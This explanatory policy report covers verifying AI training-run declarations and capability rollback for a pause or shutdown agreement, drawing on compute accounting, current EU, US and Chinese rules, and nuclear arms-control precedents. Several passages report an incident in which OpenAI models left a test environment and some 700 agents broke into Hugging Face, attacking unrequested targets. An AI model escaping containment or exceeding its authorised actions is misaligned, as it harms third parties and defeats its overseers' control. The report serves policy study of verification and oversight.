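# Verifying AI training-run reports and capability rollback as groundwork for a pause or shutdown agreement

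## What are training-run reports and capability rollback, and what would have to be verified?

A training-run report is a statement by a company or state that it has run, or is about to run, a large computation to build or improve an AI model. Capability rollback is a reduction in the AI capability that people use or could use. For example, an operator might withdraw a model from service, return to an earlier one, or delete a model. Researchers discuss both partly for their own sake and partly as preparation for an agreement between states to pause the development of advanced AI or shut some of it down.

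No states have signed such an agreement, but drafts exist. One comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it under present conditions. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop developing new AI capabilities but keep current applications in use. They concede that the political will is missing. They also assume that the two governments would not trust each other, so each would need a way to check what the other does.

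### Training, weights and chips

An AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. The largest models have hundreds of billions to trillions of them. Training is the computation that sets these numbers. It usually begins with pre-training, in which chips process an enormous amount of text and other data and adjust the weights a little at a time until the model predicts the data well. Post-training adjusts the same weights further, for instance with chosen example answers or with practice on tasks that a program can score. Inference means running the finished model to get outputs. It doesn't change the weights, and anyone with a copy of the file and suitable chips can do it. Producing the file may take tens of thousands of chips several months, but copying it requires only a storage drive.

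Training and inference both run on AI chips, specialized processors such as Nvidia's H100 that do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Most chips that run models can also train them, as MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research points out, so someone has to check a state's claim that it uses its chips only for inference.

Most proposals for monitoring AI development start with the chips, though a government could in principle monitor the data, algorithms, staff or electricity instead. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives five reasons for focusing on computing power: frontier AI requires it, outsiders can detect the equipment, suppliers can withhold it, inspectors can measure it, and few companies have it. One manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Large data centers are also conspicuous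 enough for outsiders to compare. A November 2026 item in *Our latest work*, the research group Epoch AI's list of publications, puts the capacity of Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia at 7% of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

Training gets more attention than inference because models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable, and because a developer can estimate that computation before there is a model to test. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Union's Joint Research Centre, defends using training computation as a measure for these reasons but acknowledges that its link to capability has weakened. Developers now get large gains from post-training, from training data written by other models, and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers. *Mechanisms to Verify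 International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) acknowledged that agreements might one day have to focus on post-training or inference instead. Algorithms also improve each year, so the same amount of computation produces a stronger model. A compute threshold, meaning an amount of computation or a number of chips above which a reporting duty or a limit applies, is therefore a good way to identify the most expensive projects but only a rough guide to which are most dangerous.

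### How to calculate the size of a run

The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. Erben and colleagues give a formula that needs four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilization × training time in seconds

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. It is usually between 20% and 60%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or the results of earlier steps.

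An H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilization, 20,000 such chips linked into a cluster do 20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP then takes 10²⁶ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁸) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days, which is toward the long end of the typical two to six months. Epoch AI puts the largest known run, for xAI's model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take 100,000 such chips the same 145 days. It also estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so later runs of unpublished size may well be larger.

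The answer depends on utilization and number format. The same run takes 289 days at 20% utilization and 96 days at 60%, so an inspector who has counted the chips and knows the dates can still be wrong about the size of the run by a factor of three. Chips also typically work twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

A different formula estimates training compute from the model itself, as roughly 6 × the number of weights in use × the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. The 6 comes from about two operations per weight to process each token and about four more to work out how the weights should change. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP this way, compared with 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a more detailed calculation.

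All this assumes that everyone counts the same computation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to include pre-training, fine-tuning (a form of post-training) and the generation of synthetic data that is not public. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts. Failed experiments and tests of the model do not count. Erben and colleagues argued against counting reusable synthetic data, though they noted that the EU's AI law lists it. Two honest developers could therefore report different totals for identical work. States that exchange reports would have to agree on one definition before they could treat a discrepancy as evidence of cheating. They would also have to allow for error, as the Commission does by accepting estimates within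 30%.

### Declarations and who checks them

In an agreement between states, a training-run report would be part of a declaration, which is a state's formal report of its chips, data centers, training runs or models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, describes the checking using two roles from computer security. The Prover is the government or company whose compliance is in question. The Verifier does the checking, and may be another government or a third party such as an international agency. Owners and users of large clusters would declare what they have and what they did with it.

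A declaration has to be correct, meaning its contents are true, and complete, meaning it leaves out nothing the rules cover. A developer who reports 10²⁵ FLOP for a run that used 10²⁶ has filed an incorrect declaration, and one who never mentions the run has filed an incomplete one. Omissions are generally harder to discover because the Verifier has no document to start from.

Verification ends with a finding about compliance. Enforcement is how the other parties respond to that finding, such as by imposing sanctions or ending their own restraint. In nuclear matters, the International Atomic Energy Agency verifies compliance and refers apparent violations to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. The Verifier does not always need to detect the forbidden act itself. If a Prover turns inspectors away, the other parties can presume a violation, as is done in nuclear nonproliferation.

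Developers can report a training run before it starts as well as after it ends. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which developers notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and computing providers verify the notice before granting access. EU law already requires developers to submit notices, but they go to the EU's own regulator, not to a rival state.

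### Pause, shutdown and rollback

A pause stops the development of new capabilities but lets existing models keep running. A shutdown also stops specified models or chips from running. Scher and colleagues use "halt" to mean a pause in this sense. Their draft forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The cluster in the example above would pass the upper limit in about 35 hours. The draft also bans groups of more than 16 H100-class chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities. At 40% utilization, 16 such chips would take 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴.

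Finke (2026) observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that better data and algorithms would keep improving models under a cap on training compute, so a cap alone would not amount to a pause. The MIRI draft therefore also restricts some research. Counting chips reveals little about what researchers are working on, so verifying those restrictions is a separate problem, which *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) addresses.

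The word rollback comes from nuclear policy. Hersman and Peters, in *Nuclear U-Turns* (2006), use it for a voluntary, sustained reduction in a state's intent or capability to develop or keep nuclear weapons, and they liken the process in South Korea and Taiwan to a dial that can go up as well as down. Levite, in *Never Say Never Again*, prefers "nuclear reversal". Writers on AI have not agreed on a name. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) uses its title phrase for restrictions a developer places on access to a model already in service. The European Commission speaks of recalling a model from the market, and Baker and colleagues list "halts" to the development or large-scale deployment of a risky model. Here rollback means any such step that lowers the capability in use or available. Unlike the nuclear definition, this one does not consider intent and includes temporary reductions.

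How easily a party can undo a rollback depends on how it was carried out. A company that withdraws a model but keeps the weights can put it back into service, whereas one that has deleted every copy must train the model again. By the formula, repeating a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take roughly 145 days on 20,000 chips or 29 days on 100,000, provided the data and code survive. This delay is a simple case of breakout time, the time a party leaving an agreement would need to reach the capability the agreement is meant to prevent. Breakout time can shrink during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which the stock of computing power keeps growing, so a secret project catches up with the frozen frontier sooner and the other side has less time to respond. In one worked example, cooperation can be sustained for about 19 months.

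### Four things to verify

Baker and colleagues divide the Verifier's task into four subgoals. These cover only large-scale activity, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months.

| Subgoal | What the Verifier has to establish | A violation to catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A | Declarations describe the uses of chips accurately | A state declares a small training run and carries out a larger one |
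| 1.B | The declared uses have the properties that the rules require | A state honestly declares a model that lacks a required approval |
| 2.A | Declared clusters did nothing else of size | Chips declared as running inference spend part of their time on training |
| 2.B | No large undeclared clusters exist | A hidden site trains a model on chips that appear in no declaration |

A cheating state will choose the subgoal where it is least likely to get caught, so the whole system is roughly as strong as its weakest check. If inspectors would detect 90% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden clusters, a careful violator would hide a cluster and face a 20% chance of being caught. This rule of thumb does not cover a state that spreads small violations over several subgoals.

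Large sites make 2.A demanding. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) estimates how many such runs the site could do each month. One run on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would take less than 5% of the site's monthly capacity, so the Verifier would have to account for more than 95% of the chips' time to rule one out.

A pause or shutdown needs all four subgoals because it rests on the claim that nobody bound by the agreement is doing a certain kind of work. Accurate and compliant declarations cannot establish this unless the Verifier also knows that the declared chips did nothing else and that no large undeclared clusters exist.

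Some advocates of a pause or shutdown agreement think states should work up to it. Scher and colleagues attach a staged plan to their draft, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board expects verification to begin with simpler methods such as self-reporting, because secure on-chip checks would take years to develop and install. This report examines the claim that states would find a pause or shutdown easier to agree on and verify if they first exchanged and checked training-run reports and practiced limits they could later lift. Baker and colleagues note that verifying a narrow positive claim, such as how a state used a particular set of chips, requires meeting only some of the subgoals. Reports on individual runs could therefore become routine while subgoals 2.A and 2.B remain untested.

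## What must be disclosed about large training runs today?

Current rules require developers to report to their own governments, to regulators in the markets they serve, or to the public. No law or treaty requires one state to report a training run to another, and the United States and China have only begun to discuss how to warn each other about accidents. The table compares the main rules as of December 2026 and includes a revoked American order that required more detail on training than any rule now in force.

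| Rule | Trigger | Who learns what, and when | Check | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training above 10²⁵ FLOP | The European Commission receives a notice within two weeks | Document requests, model evaluations, fines | In force; enforcement since August 2, 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP | The public sees safety documents; a state office receives incident reports, usually within 15 days | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 |
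| New York's RAISE Act | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP | Much as in California, but with incident reports within 72 hours | Fines and a new state office | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| US Order 14409 | A classified level of cyber capability | Federal agencies may try the model for up to 30 days before others get it | Government tests | Voluntary |
| White House Accord | A company's signature | The company's board receives reports | An external auditor | Voluntary; first deadline December 31, 2026 |
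| China's generative AI rules | A service for the public in mainland China | Regulators receive some filings before launch | Inspection of training data and algorithms | In force |
| US Order 14110 | Training above 10²⁶ operations | The federal government was to receive reports on planned training, weights, tests and clusters | Cluster reports to compare with training reports | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |

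### Europe's duty to notify

The EU's AI Act is the only rule now in force that requires developers to tell a government when a model has passed a set amount of training computation. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Act presumes a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP matches the most advanced models and so poses "systemic risk". The Commission's *Article 52* page says the developer must give notice within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The cluster of 20,000 H100 chips in the previous section would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about two weeks. Its owner would have planned the run well before that, so the notice can be due before training ends or even begins.

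The developer can argue in the notice that its model should not receive the classification. The European Commission can also designate a model based on other criteria, so a model below the threshold is not necessarily exempt.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand technical documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It asked developers of advanced models, whom the Commission has not named, about security and outside evaluation. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. A company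 can be fined for giving incorrect or incomplete information.

These powers are useful when a regulator already has a developer or model to ask about, but much weaker against a training run that nobody has mentioned. Evaluating a model shows what it can do, which is only a rough guide to the computation used to train it, and none of the listed powers involves counting chips in a data center. The evaluation unit is also small, with 36 people according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, published by the Chinese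 business outlet Yicai.

The Act also applies to foreign companies that supply the European market, so the European Commission can receive a notice about a run in Texas. This is the closest thing today to a training-run report that crosses a border. However, the company must submit the notice itself, and the US government has no part in the process. A developer that doesn't supply its model to the European market doesn't have to notify the Commission.

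### American and Chinese rules

The United States once planned to collect much more. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing or planning to develop the largest models. The reports would cover current and planned training, who held the weights, how the company protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behavior. The initial threshold was 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of large computing clusters would report each cluster's location and computing power.

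A government could have compared developers' reports with cluster reports only for very large sites. The order covered a cluster if its theoretical peak reached 10²⁰ operations per second. At 10¹⁵ per chip, that means 100,000 H100s, or about 50,000 if one counts the faster 8-bit operations. The 20,000-chip cluster falls short either way, so Commerce would have learned of a 10²⁶ FLOP run there only from the developer's report.

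The order also required the Commerce Department to propose a rule making American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. Under that rule, the US government would have learned about some foreign runs without asking any foreign government.

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. For training runs, its replacement, Executive Order 14409, resembles the old requirement only slightly, although PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes the two as close in structure. The new order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified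 tests of their ability to carry out cyber operations. The order does not call for developers to report how much computation went into a model, and it bars the use of its provisions to create a licensing requirement. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that a company that declines faces no penalty but may be at a disadvantage in seeking government contracts. The government also has other ways to apply pressure, and later that month it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

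A capability test can identify a dangerous model that took little computation to train. But it has two drawbacks for an agreement between states. Nobody can run the test until a model exists, by which time much of the training is over, and a foreign government cannot apply a classified threshold.

In the United States, mandatory rules come from two states, California and New York. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. They must publish information about a new model when they release it and report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarize for the office their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Developers do not have to disclose the size,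 dates or location of a run under the law. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, is similar. Both laws could still face federal opposition. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* mentions a December 2025 order on overriding state AI laws.

In the White House Accord of September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, with Greg Brockman for OpenAI, committed their companies to monitoring models during training and deployment. Each company is to have an internal team to check that the controls work, an external auditor to assess them, and an independent board committee to receive reports. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord has no penalties and does not say who picks the auditors or what standards they apply. At a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year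 and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor who follows a model through training could one day confirm to another state that a company's report is accurate, but for now the findings go to the company's own board.

China's binding rules depend mainly on whether a company provides generative AI to the public in mainland China, Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, told The Indian Express. If it does, it may have to file with regulators and pass a security assessment before launch, and regulators can examine its training data and algorithms. A model that a company trains and uses only internally seems to fall outside these rules, and Zhao says that publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as providing a service. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from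 a Chinese standards committee, covers more dangers, including models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. It recommends that developers validate safety during training, but it is non-binding guidance and gives outside evaluators no right to follow a training run.

### What Washington and Beijing tell each other

Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping ended a three-day summit in Washington on September 26, 2026 by agreeing to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also scheduled talks on AI for November. The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

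A state sends an incident notice after something has gone wrong, so that the other side does not mistake an accident for an attack. It would send training-run reports on a schedule, even if nothing had gone wrong. The consultant Paul Triolo suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger for a notice is an AI agent that gains unauthorized access to websites in either country. The victim of such a break-in may notice it independently, but a training run need not leave any trace on the other country's systems. A government can therefore infer almost nothing about what its rival is training from months without an incident notice.

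The channel could still lay some of the groundwork for training-run reporting. Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on a threshold for passing them on, and probably assign technical staff to the job. Governments would need all of this for training-run reports too. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, is less hopeful about the next step, because he thinks the September results may already be close to the limit of what the relationship allows.

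Progress in the autumn was slow. In a speech on November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Six days later, the incident channel was not yet operating and warnings still depended largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

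Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that week. On November 20 Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes a narrower version, that "no major military operation" should start without a human being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding. The understanding concerns how armed forces use AI, so even a written version would not require either side to disclose a training run. Neither article mentions launching the incident channel or exchanging testing methods.

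### The demand for a slower pace

Some of the pressure for more than this comes from the industry. A public statement published in July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", drew endorsements from AI companies. In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up (Amodei, 2026). Amodei's reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that, in the Hugging Face break-in, a group of agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

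The essay proposes three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators access like that of employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with government help where the law prevents this. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". Amodei calls the evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and Anthropic has begun to give them access. But they would mainly reassure people who already trust them, and the Chinese government has no obvious reason to rely on evaluators whom an American company chose.

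Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues for pacing AI development but calls stopping or pausing it both infeasible and undesirable. He wants coordination with China alongside continued export controls. Zhao expects Beijing to judge such a proposal by its effect on competition as well as on safety. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has gone further than Amodei, calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

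Trump rejected a slowdown on the day the September summit ended, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He also said that day that the United States led China by at least a year and that leaders don't "open it up to each other". A government that thinks it is ahead may expect to give away more than it learns by exchanging training reports. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Trump later told Fox News that both leaders want regulations, but he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" at the Shenzhen summit.

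### What a compute threshold misses

If governments did agree to exchange reports, they would probably start with a compute threshold, and the number they chose would determine which training runs were reported. Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU's threshold and below California's, while Grok 4 is above both.

Any fixed compute threshold covers less over time as algorithms improve. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years and about 6 × 10²⁴ eight months after that, which is below the EU's threshold. About four and a half years from now, it would fall below the 10²⁴ limit in MIRI's draft treaty. States could lower the threshold on a schedule, but they would then have to watch many more developers and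 smaller clusters.

Post-training is a problem mainly for rules that count each run separately. If a developer spends 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP on pre-training and later 2 × 10²⁴ on practice tasks, neither run reaches a threshold of 10²⁵, but the total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ does. The EU and California both count the total. An inspector who watches only the second run would see compute equal to a fifth of the threshold.

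Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, widens the gap. By the formula in the previous section, training a model with 30 billion weights on a trillion tokens takes 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹² = 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP. A thousand H100s at 40% utilization could do that in about five days. The new model may inherit much of the ability of a parent that took hundreds of times as much computation. The EU's guidelines therefore also count the computation behind the original model (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). They do the same for quantized copies, which store the weights with less precision to save memory. This works only if the regulator knows which model was the parent. A company that has trained on a foreign rival's outputs without permission has a reason to hide it, and may not know how much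 computation the parent took.

Training totals do not include the extra computation a model uses when it is run. At two operations per weight for each token, a model with 100 billion active weights uses about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP on an answer of 1,000 tokens. If it works through 10 million tokens first, it may solve a much harder problem while using 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, still less than a millionth of 10²⁵. Running many copies at once also adds capability. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face break-in. A training-run report could have described the models beforehand, but not how many copies OpenAI would run or what they would do together.

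### What a declaration between states would contain

None of the existing rules supplies a ready-made form, but between them and the verification proposals most of the fields are available. A useful declaration would include at least these:

| Field | Why the other state needs it | Nearest precedent or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, owner of the chips, and location | To know whom to question and where to look | Order 14110 |
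| Number and type of chips | To work out the most the site could have done | Order 14110 |
| Planned dates and FLOP, with final figures afterward | To compare the plan with what happened | The UN Scientific Advisory Board's system of advance notice |
| Counting method, including number format and synthetic data | To tell a difference in definitions from a false report | The Commission's guidelines |
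| Earlier models that the run built on or learned from | To include post-training and distillation in the total | The Commission's guidelines |
| Holders of the weights and how they protect them | To know who could run the model, or would have to delete it | Order 14110 |
| Results of capability tests | To notice a strong model that took little computation | Orders 14110 and 14409 |
| Other work on the same chips | To rule out a second, undeclared run | Baker and colleagues' subgoal 2.A |

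Some of these fields are much more sensitive than others. The dates and approximate size of a run may reveal little that a rival could not estimate, but knowing where the weights are stored and how they are protected would help a thief. States could start by disclosing the less sensitive fields and give inspectors the rest on site.

A state that reports only after training can write its report to fit whatever it wants to admit. Filing a notice beforehand commits it to a figure, and regular updates leave less room to change its account. With each update, the state could also file a commitment, or hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the training records. The hash commits the state to the records' contents without revealing them. If an inspector later saw the records and computed a different fingerprint, the state would have to explain what had changed.

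## What do earlier arms agreements show about declarations and reversals?

From 2011 to 2023, the United States and Russia sent each other declarations far more revealing than anything AI developers now file. New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. Twice a year they exchanged data on the numbers, locations and technical characteristics of these weapons, and they reported changes in between through 43 types of notification, according to the State Department. Each missile had its own identifier. Russia also had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left the factory at Votkinsk, which helped American satellites track it, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

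Each side could also make 18 short-notice inspections a year. On ten of these, inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which the hosts could cover to hide their design. By early 2021 the two countries had exchanged 21,727 notifications, about six a day, and carried out 328 inspections, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*.

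A few inspections could support many declarations partly because the declarations were detailed. Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that a rival must know about many of a state's bases to disprove a national total, but can expose a lie by visiting one base if the state reports a number for each.

Spot checks work best against large-scale cheating. Suppose a state overloads a tenth of its missiles and inspectors pick ten missiles at random over a year. They have about a 35% chance of missing every overloaded missile (0.9¹⁰), and so about a 65% chance of catching the state. If it overloads only one missile in a hundred, the chance of catching it falls to about 10%. Those odds were tolerable under New START because a few extra warheads would hardly matter between arsenals of 1,550, but in an AI agreement a single undeclared training run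 could be the whole violation.

New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). For a while, each side relied on notifications and satellites instead, but satellites cannot count the warheads inside a missile's nose cone. In September 2022 Russia declared 1,549 warheads, one fewer than the limit. The Arms Control Association reported that the US government thought Russia was probably within the limit at the end of that year but could not determine that it had stayed within it all year. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped sending notifications and data, according to the State Department (2025). The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Satellites are similarly limited in monitoring data centers, since they can photograph the buildings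 and cooling equipment but cannot show what the chips are computing.

### How inspectors began to look for omissions

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) learned from a near disaster that a correct declaration can still be incomplete. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and let the agency check it. Inspectors count containers, weigh them and take samples. For the most sensitive material, they aim for a 90–95% chance of noticing if a state diverts enough for one bomb.

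Baker finds no case of a state trying to divert that much from a declared facility under these safeguards. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret facilities instead. Iraq came close to a bomb while working in buildings next to those the inspectors visited, and other governments discovered the program only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

The treaty's standard safeguards agreement had left this gap open. Baker reports several explanations from historians and safeguards experts. Negotiators assumed that intelligence agencies would find secret sites and report them, and that most states could not build a complete fuel cycle on their own. They also thought that governments would not let inspectors roam freely, and that the IAEA had no good way to find hidden sites anyway. The assumption about intelligence agencies proved false in Iraq, and the others became less true over time.

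In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a remedy, the Model Additional Protocol. It widened what states must report and where inspectors may go (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*). Inspectors can ask to visit almost any location and wipe surfaces there for traces of nuclear material. But each state has to accept the protocol separately, and many have not. The IAEA adopted other improvements much faster because its existing agreements already allowed them. States drafting an AI agreement could therefore give inspectors some powers in advance, to use if needed.

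Even with the protocol, the agency has found it hard to establish that states' declarations are complete. For 2021, it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both kinds of agreement had undeclared material or activities. It also depends on tips. According to Baker, the agency investigated what turned out to be secret facilities in four states, and in three of them it did so mainly or entirely because of information from national intelligence agencies.

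The routine part of this system is easier to adapt to AI. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 of the agency's tools with possible AI equivalents. One equivalent is an itemized list of a data center's hardware, modeled on the lists of nuclear material that states file for each facility. Krawec rates its near-term feasibility as low because no international body has the authority to demand one.

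### Monitors at the factory gate

The Votkinsk factory was monitored much more closely under the earlier Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in 1987. That treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) recounts that thirty American inspectors lived beside the factory for thirteen years to confirm that no banned missiles came out. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

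The inspectors stayed outside the factory and monitored its fence with sensors or cameras. Anything large enough to hold a banned missile had to leave through a few designated gates, where the inspectors measured or weighed it and, if necessary, X-rayed it. This let them check what the factory shipped without learning how it built missiles.

The method was expensive, and negotiators left it out of New START, reportedly in part because it had not been very useful. It also covered only the monitored factories. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of secretly developing and flight-testing a banned missile, and the INF Treaty collapsed in 2019. Mayhew and colleagues partly blame the two governments for making too little use of the joint commission meant to settle such disputes. They advise parties to future agreements to raise suspicions in such a commission early and privately.

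Gate monitors could help count the chips that enter and leave a data center, since racks of servers are bulky, but they could not stop someone from taking a model out. A model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes at two bytes per weight, so it fits on a pocket-sized drive or can be sent over a network cable.

### Giving up a capability, for good or for a while

South Africa voluntarily dismantled its nuclear weapons program in the 1990s, so inspectors had to verify the rollback afterward and determine whether the government had declared everything it once had. According to Mayhew and colleagues, South Africa gave the IAEA "any time, anywhere" access, which allowed the agency to reconstruct the program's past activities and confirm that all weapons work had ended.

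The physics of uranium makes this kind of reconstruction easier, because the amount a plant produced should equal what remains plus what the operators used or lost. A large gap in the accounts suggests a hidden stock. It also helped that the government wanted to convince the inspectors. A state that withdraws an AI model only because a rival is doing the same may be much less forthcoming.

Even willing governments can disagree about when a reversal is final. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on ways to place surplus weapons material under international verification. They developed equipment that could confirm key characteristics of the material without revealing secret data. The project stalled as political interest faded, and the parties were still unsure what would count as irreversible.

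The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran took the opposite approach, since both sides could undo what they had agreed to. Iran accepted limits on its program, including a cap of 3.67% on uranium enrichment, and other governments lifted sanctions that they could later restore. American negotiators wanted Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, to be at least a year so that other governments would have time to respond.

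The IAEA monitored many stages of production to protect that year of warning. According to Baker, the agency continuously monitored uranium mines and mills, and the areas where Iran made centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) and stored surplus ones. Iran also needed approval from the UN Security Council, acting mostly through a commission, for a wide range of nuclear-related imports. A secret enrichment plant would therefore have needed its own secret supplies of uranium and centrifuges. Most of these measures were due to expire after 10 to 25 years.

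The sanctions had an unusual "snapback" rule. If a participant notified the Security Council of a serious breach, the council had 30 days to pass a resolution continuing sanctions relief. Otherwise the old sanctions would return automatically, as Debevoise & Plimpton's *United Nations, European Union and United Kingdom Reimposed Sanctions on Iran* (2025) explains. Any of the five permanent members can normally veto sanctions to protect a friendly state, but under snapback a veto could only block the continuation of relief.

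The United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, after which Iran gradually abandoned its commitments, according to The Media Line's *Iran Tells UN Its Nuclear Restrictions Under Resolution 2231 Have Expired*. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which contained about 264 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough for a bomb, so Iran had material for about ten bombs if it enriched the stock further.

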